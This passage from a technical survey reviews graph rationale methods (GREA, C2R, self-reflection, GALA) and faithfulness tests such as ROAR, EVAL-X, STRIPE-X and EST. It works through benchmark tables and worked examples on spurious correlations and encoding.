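Wu and colleagues also measured how well the complement's classifier predicts the label. At *b* = 0.9, it was right on 33.4 percent of the test graphs, no better than guessing. On the sentences of Graph-SST2, it was right 81.1 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for predictions from DIR's rationale. The complement there evidently still contains much of the sentiment, so it is a mistake to treat it as irrelevant background.

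### GREA: removing and replacing the environment

GREA, from Liu, Zhao and colleagues, calls the complement the environment and swaps it in the form of vectors. One GNN gives each node *v* a probability *m_v* of belonging to the rationale. Another processes the whole graph and computes a vector *h_v* for each node. GREA then forms one vector for the rationale and one for the environment:

$$h^{(r)}=\sum_v m_v h_v,\qquad h^{(e)}=\sum_v(1-m_v)h_v$$

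The model trains on two kinds of example. For removal, it predicts the label of graph *i* from its rationale vector alone. For replacement, it adds the environment vector of another graph *j* and must still predict the label of graph *i*:

$$h_{(i,j)}=h_i^{(r)}+h_j^{(e)}$$

Liu, Zhao and colleagues work with vectors because joining parts of two molecules into one graph is chemically and technically difficult. Because this is late masking, the rationale vector keeps traces of its original environment even after that environment is swapped for another. A batch of 32 graphs provides 31 additional examples for each graph. A penalty keeps the average of *m* near a chosen size.

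Replacement made a large difference on a dataset of 595 polymers, where the task was to predict how easily oxygen passes through the material. With GCN as the network, GREA explained 94 percent of the variation with replacement and 46 percent without it. Adding replacement to DIR raised its figure from 14 to 92 percent. On the much larger MolHIV dataset, with GIN as the network, replacement raised GREA's AUC only from 77.7 to 79.3.

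These gains don't show that GREA avoids spurious correlations. Liu, Zhao and colleagues split the polymers randomly into training and test sets, so any shortcut in the training data also worked in the test data. Replacement may have helped mainly by giving the model more varied examples when data were scarce.

### C2R and a comparison on Spurious-Motif

*Cooperative Classification and Rationalization for Graph Generalization* (Yue, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduces C2R, which trains an ordinary classifier and a select-then-predict model together. After each round, C2R sorts the complement vectors of all training graphs into *k* clusters, which it treats as environments. A generator then changes the vector of each whole graph to resemble a different cluster, and C2R trains the classifier to predict the same label from the changed vector. To guide the selector, C2R also rewards rationale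 vectors that share information with the classifier's vector for the whole graph.

Yue and colleagues compared C2R with earlier methods on their own version of Spurious-Motif, with 3,000 training graphs. GIL also clusters complements, but only within each batch. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | GIN, *b* = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | GCN, *b* = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selector | 39.5 | 38.7 | 37.7 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 35.7 |
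| DIR | 44.4 | 48.9 | 41.3 | 42.8 | 44.7 | 45.9 |
| GREA | 42.5 | 53.3 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| GSAT | 45.2 | 55.7 | 47.3 | 36.3 | 36.0 | 39.3 |
| GIL | 50.1 | 57.3 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| C2R | 52.0 | 59.1 | 56.0 | 51.6 | 58.4 | 62.0 |

C2R did best throughout. With GIN, all five methods with a selector did better at *b* = 0.7 than at 0.5, even though a stronger spurious correlation should make the task harder. With GCN, C2R's best result was at *b* = 0.9. Differences of a few points mean little because results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 15 points for GREA at *b* = 0.7 and 14 for C2R at *b* = 0.5, both with GIN.

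C2R worked best on Spurious-Motif with three clusters, which is the true number of bases, but nobody knows the right number for a set of real molecules. Rewarding a rationale for resembling the whole graph could also bring background information back into the rationale, particularly since C2R, like GREA, masks nodes after message passing.

### Running the selector again

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, try to filter out the base without swapping anything. Like Tai and colleagues in their work on self-consistency, they run a trained selector on its own output. They then multiply the new edge scores by the old ones:

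$$Z^{(t)}=F\big(G\odot Z^{(t-1)}\big)\cdot Z^{(t-1)}$$

*F* is the selector, *G* is the graph and *Z* contains the edge scores, which start at 1. Each run multiplies an edge's current score by its new one, so the score can only fall. An edge of the house that scores 0.95 on both runs ends up at 0.90, and an edge of the ladder that scores 0.70 and then 0.40 ends up at 0.28.

Part of the effect would occur even if the selector's scores stayed the same in every run. GSAT gives irrelevant edges a score near 0.7, and multiplying that score over four runs reduces it to 0.24, while an edge at 0.98 only falls to 0.92. The ranking of the edges doesn't change, but the predictor receives a much cleaner graph. This may be why accuracy often rose over several runs in Cai and colleagues' experiments while the explanation AUC hardly changed.

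They also fine-tune the model to give similar scores on each run. The table shows GSAT with two architectures, GIN and LE (the one Wu and colleagues used on this dataset).

| | Accuracy, *b* = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Explanation AUC, *b* = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, one run | 52.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| GIN, repeated | 53.4 | 47.9 | 44.0 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
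| GIN, repeated and fine-tuned | 54.1 | 49.2 | 42.5 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 80.1 |
| LE, one run | 42.6 | 45.8 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 72.3 |
| LE, repeated | 51.7 | 48.7 | 40.8 | 79.4 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| LE, repeated and fine-tuned | 54.4 | 58.0 | 43.5 | 81.5 | 79.9 | 73.8 |

With GIN, the explanations agree much better with the motif after fine-tuning, but accuracy barely changes and falls slightly at *b* = 0.9. With LE, accuracy improves by about 12 points at the two weaker settings but only two at *b* = 0.9. The method thus helps accuracy least where the shortcut is strongest. A selector that confidently picks the ladder will pick it again on the next run, and fine-tuning rewards that consistency.

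Some losses on datasets with weak shortcuts are large, though Cai and colleagues describe them as small. After fine-tuning, GSAT with GIN fell from 73.8 to 61.8 on MolBACE, a set of drug-like molecules, but rose from 77.6 to 96.9 on MolHIV. GREA, C2R and GSAT all scored around 80 or lower on MolHIV, so such a large gain may reflect a difference in measurement.

### When invariance doesn't identify the cause

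The cause is easy to define in Spurious-Motif because the motif always matches the label. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) studies graphs whose causal part matches the label only with probability 1 − α, which is the same in every environment. The spurious part matches it with probability 1 − β, where β depends on the environment.

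Suppose the causal part matches the label 75 percent of the time, while the spurious part matches it 90 percent of the time in one environment and 80 percent in another. In the combined data, the spurious part matches the label 85 percent of the time, so a model trained for accuracy will select it. DIR or GREA would then treat the causal part as the complement and swap it between graphs while keeping the labels. After the swap, the causal part matches the label only half the time, no better than chance, while the spurious part still matches it 85 percent of the time. Training on the swapped graphs therefore reinforces the wrong selection. Swapping can't correct a selection that reverses the causal and spurious parts, though it can improve one that is mostly right.

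Chen and colleagues conclude that the data must vary enough to expose every shortcut. If ladders accompany houses equally often in every environment, their relation to the label is as stable as the motif's, so invariance can't distinguish the two. Artificial environments created from the model's own split add no information about which part causes the label.

Even enough variation isn't sufficient if nobody recorded which graph came from which environment. In another of their examples, the parts match the label as follows:

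| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal part | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Spurious part | 90% | 70% | 80% |

When the environments are labelled, the causal part is easy to find because its row doesn't change, but in the combined data the two parts look the same. A second pair of environments with the roles of the two parts reversed would produce identical combined data, so any algorithm that sees only the combined data must fail on at least one of the two pairs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, two methods that try to infer the environments did worse than ordinary training.

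GALA requires a further assumption, that either the motif or the shortcut is consistently more closely linked to the label than the other. It first trains an assistant model that tends to rely on shortcuts. It then compares graphs of the same class that the assistant classified correctly with those it misclassified, to find the subgraph they share. If the assistant uses ladders to predict "house", the houses it misclassifies are mostly attached to trees and wheels, so only the house appears in both groups. The comparison depends on the assistant having learned the shortcut and not the motif.

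### Swapped complements that change the label

The old label must also still apply to the graph after a swap. Since a house and a cycle differ by one edge, a selector that misses that edge turns a house into a cycle, and training then teaches the model to label a cycle as a house. In a molecule, the effect of a functional group can depend on the atoms around it, which violates the assumption *Y* ⊥ *S* | *C*. The assumption also fails for the majority vote between red and blue nodes. If the rationale contains 31 blue nodes and the new complement contains 50 red ones, the label should change from positive to negative, but the training label stays positive.

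Wu and colleagues describe a case in which no split works. Suppose each graph contains several houses or several cycles, and the spurious feature is whether these motifs are connected in a line or a ring. A selector can't keep the motifs and leave out their arrangement, because the arrangement consists of the motifs themselves. They also note that DIR can only swap in bases from the training data. If star-shaped bases first appear in testing, the model may never have learned to ignore them.

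The swapped complements may also be too similar to one another. Wang and colleagues grouped GREA's environment vectors on Spurious-Motif at *b* = 0.9 and found five clusters. One contained most of the vectors, even though the data have three bases, so most replacements added much the same background. Their method, GRBE, mixes the edges of two complements into a new one and attaches it to the rationale as an actual graph, which produced 34 clusters. They report average improvements of 7.65 percent in finding the rationale and 6.11 percent in classification, but warn that complements with too much random structure take the new graphs too far from the original data.

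### A correlation that the selector creates

All these methods look for spurious correlations in the dataset. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues) shows that a selector can create a spurious correlation even if the dataset has none. The predictor learns only from the parts of the input that the selector selects, and that selection can depend on the label.

Suppose a dataset has 100 positive and 100 negative graphs, and 80 in each class contain the same meaningless fragment, such as three nodes in a row. Early in training, the selector happens to show the fragment more often in positive graphs:

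| | Positive graphs | Negative graphs | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the fragment | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Selector shows the fragment | 60 | 20 | 75% |

The predictor learns to assign the positive class a probability of 0.75 when it sees the fragment. This rewards the selector for showing the fragment for more positive graphs and fewer negative ones, until it shows the fragment only for positive graphs. This is encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition. Swapping complements wouldn't help, because the misleading correlation isn't between the cause and its background.

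As a remedy, Liu, Niu and colleagues use the opponent mentioned earlier, a second selector that they call the attacker. With *g* for the selector, *p* for the predictor, *a* for the attacker and *H* for the classification loss, training alternates between two steps:

$$\min_{a}\ H\big(y_{\text{wrong}},\,p(a(x))\big)$$

$$\min_{g,p}\ H\big(y,\,p(g(x))\big)+\min_{p}\ H\big(\text{equal probabilities},\,p(a(x))\big)$$

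The first step trains the attacker to make the predictor output a randomly chosen wrong class, and the second adds a correction to the usual training. In the example, the attacker selects the fragment in negative graphs, the predictor classifies them as positive, and the correction lowers the predictor's confidence.

The correction doesn't make the predictor ignore the fragment at once. Suppose the selector shows a pattern in every positive graph that contains it, and the attacker shows it in every negative graph that contains it. From the formula Liu, Niu and colleagues derive, the predictor's probability of "positive" for that pattern settles at the following values:

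| Pattern | In positive graphs | In negative graphs | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless fragment | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Real evidence, sometimes also in negative graphs | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Real evidence, only in positive graphs | 80 of 100 | None | 1.00 |
| Ladder that correlates with the label | 90 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.97 |

Without the attacker, the fragment could also reach a probability of 1. With the attacker, the loss for the fragment can't fall below 0.29, so the selector does better by switching to real evidence. After that, only the correction still acts on the fragment, and the probability moves to 0.5. In the last row, though, the attacker hardly affects a shortcut already in the data, because a ladder that is much more common in one class looks just like real evidence.

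On beer reviews, the attacker usually flipped the predictions of a model trained without the correction. Against a model trained with the correction, the attacker succeeded about half the time, which is chance level for two classes.

Liu, Niu and colleagues also tested the method on BA-2Motifs and on GOODMotif, which has three classes. They added it to Lei and colleagues' original design and to FR, a version in which the selector and predictor share an encoder. F1 measures the overlap between the selected nodes and the annotated motif. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs, with standard deviations for F1.

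| | BA-2Motifs, accuracy | BA-2Motifs, F1 | GOODMotif, accuracy | GOODMotif, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 95.2 | 36.4 ± 3.8 | 62.1 | 43.2 ± 3.6 |
| With attacker | 95.2 | 40.0 ± 2.5 | 63.7 | 44.6 ± 2.5 |
| FR | 96.4 | 39.6 ± 5.2 | 64.5 | 44.3 ± 3.6 |
| FR with attacker | 96.5 | 42.3 ± 3.0 | 66.5 | 46.1 ± 3.9 |

F1 rose in all four comparisons, but by less than four points, and the gains were no larger than the variation between runs. The rationales also remained poor. On BA-2Motifs, the motif makes up five of the 25 nodes in each graph and the models selected about 20 percent of the nodes, so random selection would give an F1 of about 20. The best model scored about twice that, although it classified 96.5 percent of the graphs correctly.

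## Tests of whether a rationale is faithful

Most papers on select-then-predict models compare the rationale with an object or motif that people have annotated. This measures plausibility, and a model can score almost perfectly on it even when the rationale omits the features the model uses. In their 2026 paper on degenerate explanations, Azzolin and colleagues demonstrated this by colouring two corner superpixels in every MNIST-75sp graph so that the colour identified the digit. They trained GSAT and SMGNN to classify the graphs while giving high scores only to the digit and its immediate surroundings. The explanations matched that target with F1 scores of 99 percent. When the researchers swapped the colours between classes, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 0.1 percent for SMGNN and 3.4 percent for GSAT, which showed that both models depended on the corners their explanations left out.

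Tests of faithfulness change the input and measure the effect on a prediction. They differ in what they change and in which model's prediction they measure.

### Deletion and insertion

In the deletion test, researchers remove pixels from an image, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and record the class probability after each step. In the insertion test, they start with an empty or blurred image and restore pixels in the same order. The area under the probability curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

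Suppose an image has four regions. Removing them in the order given by one ranking lowers the probability of "water bird" from 0.95 to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which gives an area under the curve of 0.30. With another ranking, the probability falls to 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.05, and the area is 0.65. The first area is smaller because the first ranking places the important region earlier.

Removing pixels may also lower the predicted probability only because the classifier never trained on images with missing parts, as *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, report that explanation methods can rank very differently depending on whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first.

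With a select-then-predict model, the result of a test also depends on whether the altered image goes to the predictor alone or to the whole model. If a hard mask on the raw image stays fixed, changing the pixels outside the rationale can't affect the output, so the rationale always passes a sufficiency test. The test is informative only if the selector runs again on the altered image.

### ROAR and the shape of the mask

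*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid testing a classifier on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Researchers compute an explanation for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked pixels, for instance the top 30 percent, with a constant. They then train a new classifier on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A large drop means the explanation found informative pixels. The original experiments used five training runs for each method and level of removal, so comparing ten methods at five levels would take 250 runs.

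A retrained classifier's accuracy may not fall until every copy of some redundant information is gone. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports that on CIFAR-10, accuracy didn't fall for three explanation methods until they had removed 70 percent of the pixels. The original classifier may still have used the removed pixels, because a retrained one can learn to use others. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly argues that ROAR indicates more about how well a method finds a dataset's key features than about what one particular model relies on, because it measures a series of retrained models.

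The retrained classifier can also learn from the shape of the mask. In an example from Rong and colleagues, the class is whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR blacks it out. The retrained classifier then predicts the class from the position of the black area and stays accurate, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

They separate this effect from the information in the remaining pixels. With *C* for the class, *M* for the mask and *x′* for the altered image,

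$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third cancels the second if the mask cannot be inferred from the altered image. In the left-or-right example with black fill, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the image still reveals the class completely. If the fill hid the mask perfectly, they would be 0, 1 and 1 bits, and the total would be zero.

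The same leak can make a bad explanation look good if researchers retrain a classifier on the selected pixels instead of removing them. Jethani and colleagues object that the new classifier can learn whatever code the selector uses. When L2X encodes a digit in the position of a single pixel, a retrained classifier could learn to predict the digit from that position, as L2X's own predictor did.

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD, fills each gap by interpolating between neighbouring pixels and adding noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. The rankings then depend less on the order of removal. ROAD also needs no retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99 percent. However, *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this fill relies on properties of images and can't be used for other kinds of data.

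The shape of a mask affects the results of both tests. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half the pixels of bird photographs without using the classifier to choose them. A retrained network was 71.0 percent accurate when they removed scattered random pixels, but only 28.2 percent accurate when they removed one random rectangle of the same total size. Under ROAR, the rectangle would therefore count as a far better explanation.

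Song and colleagues then blurred the importance maps of real explanation methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A selector that chooses superpixels would probably have the same advantage over one that chooses single pixels, regardless of which better reflects what its predictor uses.

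### EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, uses a separate evaluator that can't learn the selector's code. Like the predictor in REAL-X, the evaluator trains on inputs with randomly hidden features. It then receives the rationales, and its average log-likelihood is the score:

$$\text{EVAL-X}=\mathbb E\big[\log q(y\mid x_v=a)\big]$$

Here *v* is the set of selected features, *a* contains their values and *y* is the label. This test exposed L2X's single-pixel selections on MNIST. On chest X-rays, where about half the patients had an enlarged heart, L2X and REAL-X were both 75.0 percent accurate with their own predictors. With the evaluator, L2X's accuracy fell to 54.0 percent and REAL-X's to 70.3 percent.

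EVAL-X's accuracy can change very little when a selection leaves out a control-flow feature. On the first of Jethani and colleagues' artificial datasets, EVAL-X was 68.4 percent accurate on L2X's selections, which usually left out that feature, and 68.6 percent accurate on REAL-X's, which always included it.

Encoding by prediction can be equally hard to notice. A selector might recognise a water bird by its bill but show only the lake. If 95 percent of the birds on lakes are water birds, the evaluator then gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, which is a nearly perfect score, because the lake does support the label.

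### Weak and strong detection of encoding

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for such tests. A test weakly detects encoding if the explanations with the best possible score don't encode. It strongly detects encoding if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every explanation that does. The stronger standard matters when the size of the rationale is limited, because the best possible score may then be unattainable.

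ROAR fails even the weak standard. In the three-bit example, the encoding selector shows *a* or *b*, depending on *c*, and ROAR removes the displayed bit. The other two bits don't help predict the label, so the encoding selection gets the best possible score.

EVAL-X meets the weak standard but not the strong one, because it scores the encoding selection (−0.44) above a constant selection of *c* (−0.69). Selecting both *c* and the bit that decides the label would score higher still (−0.33), but a selector limited to one bit can't select both.

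STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[I(E_v;y\mid x_v=a)\big]$$

The mutual information measures how much the selector's choice, *E_v*, reveals about the label beyond the displayed values. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. The table gives the formula's values for the three-bit example, with α = 20 as in Puli and colleagues' experiments.

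| Selection | Encodes | EVAL-X | Mutual information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* and the bit that decides | No | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| *a* or *b*, depending on *c* | Yes | −0.44 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Always *a* | No | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always *c* | No | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

An explanation that doesn't encode cannot score below the negative entropy of the label, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes. In this example, the encoding selection scores below that threshold for any α above about 2.5. A user can therefore check a single explanation against the threshold without comparing it with another.

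To estimate the penalty, Puli and colleagues train a classifier to predict from the displayed values whether the selector would have chosen those features. The classifier predicts once with the label as an input and once without it. If adding the label changes the prediction, the explanation is encoding.

The three methods were tested on the cat and dog pictures, in which a colour determines which of two animals supplies the label. Higher scores are better in every column, and the best possible ROAR score is 0.69.

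| Selection | Encodes | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the deciding picture | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower right picture | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Encoding by position | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Encoding by prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Encoding by control flow | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gave two of the three encoding selections the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranked those two above the constant selection, which does not encode anything. Only STRIPE-X scored all three encoding selections below −0.69 and both the best explanation and the constant selection above it. STRIPE-X also scored REAL-X below −0.69 when REAL-X could show only one patch.

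Puli and colleagues then applied STRIPE-X to Llama 3, a language model. They gave it short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for a film. The final sentence of each review either left the adjectives unchanged or gave an instruction to swap them. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and for every word it had relied on. Its explanations scored −2.78. In more than 70 percent of cases, Llama 3 named the correct adjective but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied to the film.

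Errors in the learned models that STRIPE-X relies on affect its score. In the cat and dog task, the colour and the deciding picture fully determine the label, so a perfect evaluator would score that selection 0 rather than −0.34. A large α magnifies any error in the estimated penalty and can make a faithful explanation look like a code, while a small α can let a code go undetected. Both EVAL-X and STRIPE-X can explain either the data or a model. To explain a model, researchers replace the true labels with the model's outputs.

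### The fidelity metrics for graphs

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X usually rely on random masks, which are poorly suited to graphs because masking can change a graph's true label. Tests for graphs usually edit the graph and leave the model unchanged.

| Metric | Edit | A faithful rationale should |
|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Delete the complement | Keep the prediction |
| RFid− | Delete random edges of the complement | Keep the prediction |
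| Complement swapping | Replace the complement with another graph's | Keep the prediction |
| Fid+ | Delete the rationale | Change the prediction |
| RFid+ | Delete random edges of the rationale | Change the prediction |

The first three metrics measure sufficiency and the last two measure necessity. Fid− and Fid+ usually report the change in the probability of the predicted class. If a model gives "house" a probability of 0.95 for a whole graph, 0.90 for the rationale alone and 0.30 for the graph without the rationale, then Fid− is 0.05 and Fid+ is 0.65.

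*Reconsidering Faithfulness* (Azzolin et al., 2025) proves that these metrics aren't interchangeable. For the same rationale, two ways of editing the complement can give sufficiency scores that differ by as much as the scale allows. The choice of edit can also change which model scores highest. The researchers compared GSAT with LECI, a GNN designed to ignore misleading parts of a graph, on Motif2, a dataset of graphs with planted motifs. When they only deleted edges, GSAT scored 84 for sufficiency and LECI scored 82. When they also swapped complements, LECI led by 81 to 78. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, but they show that a ranking means little unless the exact edit is reported with it.

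Fid+ and RFid+ also don't penalize a rationale for including irrelevant edges. Suppose only one edge in a rationale matters, and RFid+ deletes each edge with a probability of 0.3. The important edge is deleted 30 percent of the time whether the rationale has two edges or a hundred. Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges, set as a share of the average graph size in the dataset. With one deletion, the important edge is removed half the time from a two-edge rationale and 1 percent of the time from a hundred-edge one. When they enlarged GSAT's rationales on Motif2 from the top 30 percent of edges to the top 90 percent, RFid+ rose from 18 to 21, while their metric fell from 54 to 34.

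A stricter definition of faithfulness doesn't solve the problem for ordinary GNNs. A rationale is strictly faithful if every change to it affects the output and no change to the complement affects the output at all. Some GNNs are injective, meaning they compute different vectors for any two graphs whose structure or features message passing can distinguish. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the only strictly faithful explanation for such a network is the whole graph or, if the task is to label a single node, every node whose messages can reach it. This explanation is the same whatever the network has learned, so it is useless. A useful explanation of an ordinary GNN has to leave out parts whose effect is below some chosen threshold.

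The result doesn't apply to self-explainable GNNs, whose predictors can ignore the complement, though many don't in practice. Azzolin and colleagues cite Christiansen and colleagues (2023), who found that the predictors in popular models seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations. Azzolin and colleagues tried to reduce leakage by pooling only the nodes in the rationale, which raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Forcing irrelevant scores to zero helped one model, RAGE, but GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 fell from 92 to 53 percent because the model no longer trained properly.

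### EST: the worst change outside the rationale

Each fidelity metric uses one kind of edit, so a degenerate explanation can pass if the model is insensitive to that edit. In the four-colour example, the label depends on the numbers of red and blue nodes, so deleting edges never exposes the degenerate explanation. Fid− also fails to flag the green node, because a graph without red or blue nodes counts as negative. Fid+ fails to flag it too, because the predictor relies on the green node to read the code, so removing the node disrupts the prediction and the node counts as necessary.

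The extension sufficiency test, or EST, from the 2026 paper by Azzolin and colleagues, covers all edits that leave the rationale intact:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

*G′* is any subgraph of the original graph *G* that contains the rationale *R*. The whole model *f*, including the selector, runs again on *G′*, and *d* measures how much the output changes. EST takes the largest change instead of the average. If one edit in fifty reverses the prediction, the average change in the label is only 0.02, but the maximum is 1.

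A real graph contains too many such subgraphs to test them all, so the algorithm draws them at random. It keeps each node outside the rationale with probability one half, then does the same with the remaining edges. In their experiments, Azzolin and colleagues allowed 50 edits per graph and rejected an explanation if any edit changed the label or left the model's prediction nearly undecided.

They also prove that, if EST tested every subgraph, it would accept all prime implicants and reject any minimal explanation that is not also a prime implicant.

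### A comparison on explanations known to be unfaithful

Earlier studies usually validated faithfulness metrics by comparing their results with annotations or by checking whether scores worsened as explanations became more random. Azzolin and colleagues instead built explanations they knew were unfaithful. They trained GSAT, SMGNN and DIR to classify graphs correctly while giving as explanations irrelevant nodes assigned to each class: the green or violet node on RBGV, corner superpixels on MNIST-75sp, carbon or hydrogen atoms on MUTAG, and a comma or full stop on SST2P.

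A good metric should reject as many of these explanations as possible. To check for false alarms, the researchers also trained models to show everything relevant, such as all the blue nodes in a positive RBGV graph. A good metric should reject almost none of these models' explanations. The table gives the percentage of explanations rejected, as a range across the three models.

| | Unfaithful: RBGV | MNIST-75sp | MUTAG | SST2P | Sufficient: RBGV | MNIST-75sp |
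|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 | 1 | 1–22 |
| RFid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 | 0–1 | 1–15 |
| Complement swapping | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 | 76–93 | 35–86 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 | – | – |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 | 1 | 1–7 |

EST was the most reliable of these metrics. RFid− and complement swapping rejected almost none of the unfaithful explanations on RBGV, and Fid+ rejected almost none on MUTAG.

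On RBGV, complement swapping accepted nearly all the unfaithful explanations and rejected most of the sufficient ones, probably because it takes the new complement from another graph with the same label. If the rationale is a violet node, the new complement contains all the red and blue nodes of another graph with a blue majority, so the prediction stays the same. But if the rationale is 40 blue nodes, the new complement may contain 45 red ones from a larger graph, and the prediction correctly changes because red nodes now outnumber blue ones.

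EST still missed about half the unfaithful explanations on RBGV, probably because random edits rarely overturn a large majority. With 40 blue and 30 red nodes, blue loses its majority in about one in seven random subgraphs, so 50 attempts almost always find a reversal. With 80 blue and 20 red nodes, a random half contains about 40 blue and 10 red, and blue almost never loses its majority. A larger budget raised the rejection rate for GSAT to about 65 percent. A search that deliberately removed blue nodes would find a reversal immediately, but the auditor would have to suspect that blue nodes mattered.

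EST can also reject a faithful explanation. Half a molecule may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may change for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false rejections because they consider it worse to approve an explanation that misleads users. But false rejections make the results on real molecules hard to interpret. For example, EST rejected 64.5 percent of GSAT's explanations on MUTAG after ordinary training, and some of those may be faithful.

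EST also can't detect redundancy. GSAT's explanations on SST2P were entire sentences, and EST rejected none of them because nothing was left outside the rationale to change. Deleting a fixed number of edges from the rationale would reveal the redundancy, since most deletions would have little effect. But that test can't replace EST, because it would not flag a code such as the green node, which the predictor needs.

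### Which test answers which question

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Does the rationale match what people expect? | Overlap with annotations |
| Which pixels carry information about the label in this dataset? | ROAR, or ROAD to limit leakage through the mask |
| Do the displayed values support the label by themselves? | EVAL-X |
| Does the choice of what to show reveal the label? | STRIPE-X |
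| How does this classifier respond as important pixels disappear or return? | Deletion and insertion |
| Can something outside the rationale change this model's prediction? | EST on graphs; on images, edits to the complement with the selector run again |
| Does the rationale contain parts that the model doesn't need? | Deleting a fixed number of elements from the rationale |
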